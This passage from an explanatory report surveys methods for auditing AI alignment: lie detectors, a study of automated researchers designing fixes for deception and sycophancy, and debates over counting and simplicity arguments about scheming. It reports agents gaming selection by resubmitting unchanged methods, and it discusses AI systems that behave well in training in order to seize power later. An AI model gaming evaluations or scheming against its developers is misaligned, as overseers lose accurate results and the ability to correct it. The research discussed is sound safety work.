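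To estimate λ, the auditor needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as a program that checks the claimed property directly or a set of cases with known answers. A language model from a different company may not be independent enough. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mention a study in which a judge learned to accept certain wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too.

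An auditor's trained detectors can also fail on new kinds of cases. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to recognise lies by four large language models. On types of lies absent from the training data, larger detectors did better, but access to more of the model's internal layers did not always help. An auditor who relies on such a detector should test it on types of lies it was not trained on.

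### Training methods found by automated alignment researchers

Shared errors are a particular concern when AI systems design training methods meant to make other AI systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is not aligned. They expect this problem even if no AI system sabotages the work, because much of alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise.

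*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies problems that existing benchmarks can measure. An earlier version had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Each method was a program that trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, so the methods were automatically designed learning algorithms. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and an automatic check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

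The researchers tested the methods beyond those benchmarks in three ways:

| Test | Result | Had it influenced the choice of method? |
|---|---|---|
| One further benchmark per failure, hidden from the agents | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures | No, for this result |
| Simulated conversations of one, three or five turns, run by an auditing tool called Petri | The selected method beat the untrained model in almost every case | No |
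| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement persisted | No |

After recording the first result, the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to put through the other two tests. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark a validation set, and they treat Petri as the real test.

This is good evidence that the methods do more than fit the benchmarks used to find them. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, since methods developed on only one did not generalise. However, the researchers chose the ten failures for being well known and plausible, so the ten are not a random sample of possible failures. Even with a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Petri also uses language models to judge conversations, so it may share errors with the search benchmarks that used such judges. The study did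 not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. This search optimised for the Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence of generalisation than the small models' Petri results.

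The agents also tried to exploit the selection process. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reruns ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted.

### Counting arguments about unknown situations

For some of the situations that worry people most, auditors have no task distribution to sample from and no obvious axis along which to vary their tests. For example, an agent much more capable than today's might gain an opportunity to seize power that never arose in training. Many goals may fit its training rewards equally well but could lead to very different behaviour once it has that opportunity. Several researchers have tried to infer from general facts about learners which goal training would produce.

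In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether an AI might behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He considers an argument based on counting the goals that are compatible with high rewards. A system that earns high rewards without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing what the rewards measure. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now would serve all of them. Most of the compatible goals therefore belong to schemers, which might suggest that training is likely to produce one. Carlsmith relies on a looser version, that scheming should be taken seriously because many routes lead to it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

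Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. In the three-bit example, eight functions agree with the five training labels, and only one of them is the first-bit rule. Counting gives that rule a probability of 12.5%, but the single-bit learner returns it every time. The no-free-lunch theorem also assumes equal weight for each function, which leaves out the learner's bias. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a distinct goal that training selects from a list. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

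In the discussion that followed, defenders of counting, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, objected that the comparison should count the parameter settings that lead to each outcome, or weight the outcomes by simplicity, rather than count functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that random parameter settings produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. Counting parameter settings can therefore explain generalisation, so the failure of counting functions doesn't refute it.

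But neither side has the numbers needed for a count over parameters. Suppose a million scheming goals and ten other goals all fit the training rewards. If training produces each of the ten with probability 5% and each of the million with probability 0.00005%, the two groups are equally likely. If every scheming goal were ten times less likely relative to the others, the probability of scheming would fall to 9%. The number of goals is the same in both cases, so the probability of scheming depends on the learner's inductive biases, which the argument was supposed to reveal. Results from small networks do not show how many parameter settings of a large agent correspond to a given goal.

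### Simplicity arguments about goals

A related argument for expecting scheming is that training favours simple goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while a system that does not scheme needs a goal that matches what its developers reward. Carlsmith gives this argument limited weight. A capable model already represents a great deal about the world, so specifying one of the things it represents as a goal may take hardly any more bits than specifying another. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, a goal that was ten bits simpler would be about a thousand times as likely, but one that was a single bit simpler would be only twice as likely. Scheming also requires extra reasoning about how to behave in training, and training may penalise the extra computation.

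As with the three-bit inputs, simplicity depends on the language of description. In CoinRun, "move right" is shorter than "reach the coin" if the language describes positions on the screen and has no word for coins. If the language has a basic term for each object, the two may be equally short. An auditor who has already seen agents run past the coin could easily choose the first language and attribute the behavior to a preference for simplicity.

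An auditor could test the argument by fixing the measure of simplicity before training anything, then drawing many pairs of goals from a generator and running a conflict test like the CoinRun one on each pair. If the simpler goal won in all of 300 independently drawn pairs, the auditor could be 95% confident that it would lose in at most 1% of pairs from that generator. Repeating the experiment with larger agents would test whether the pattern holds as model size increases. These tests would still not cover goals that only a much more capable agent could represent, because the generator could not include them.
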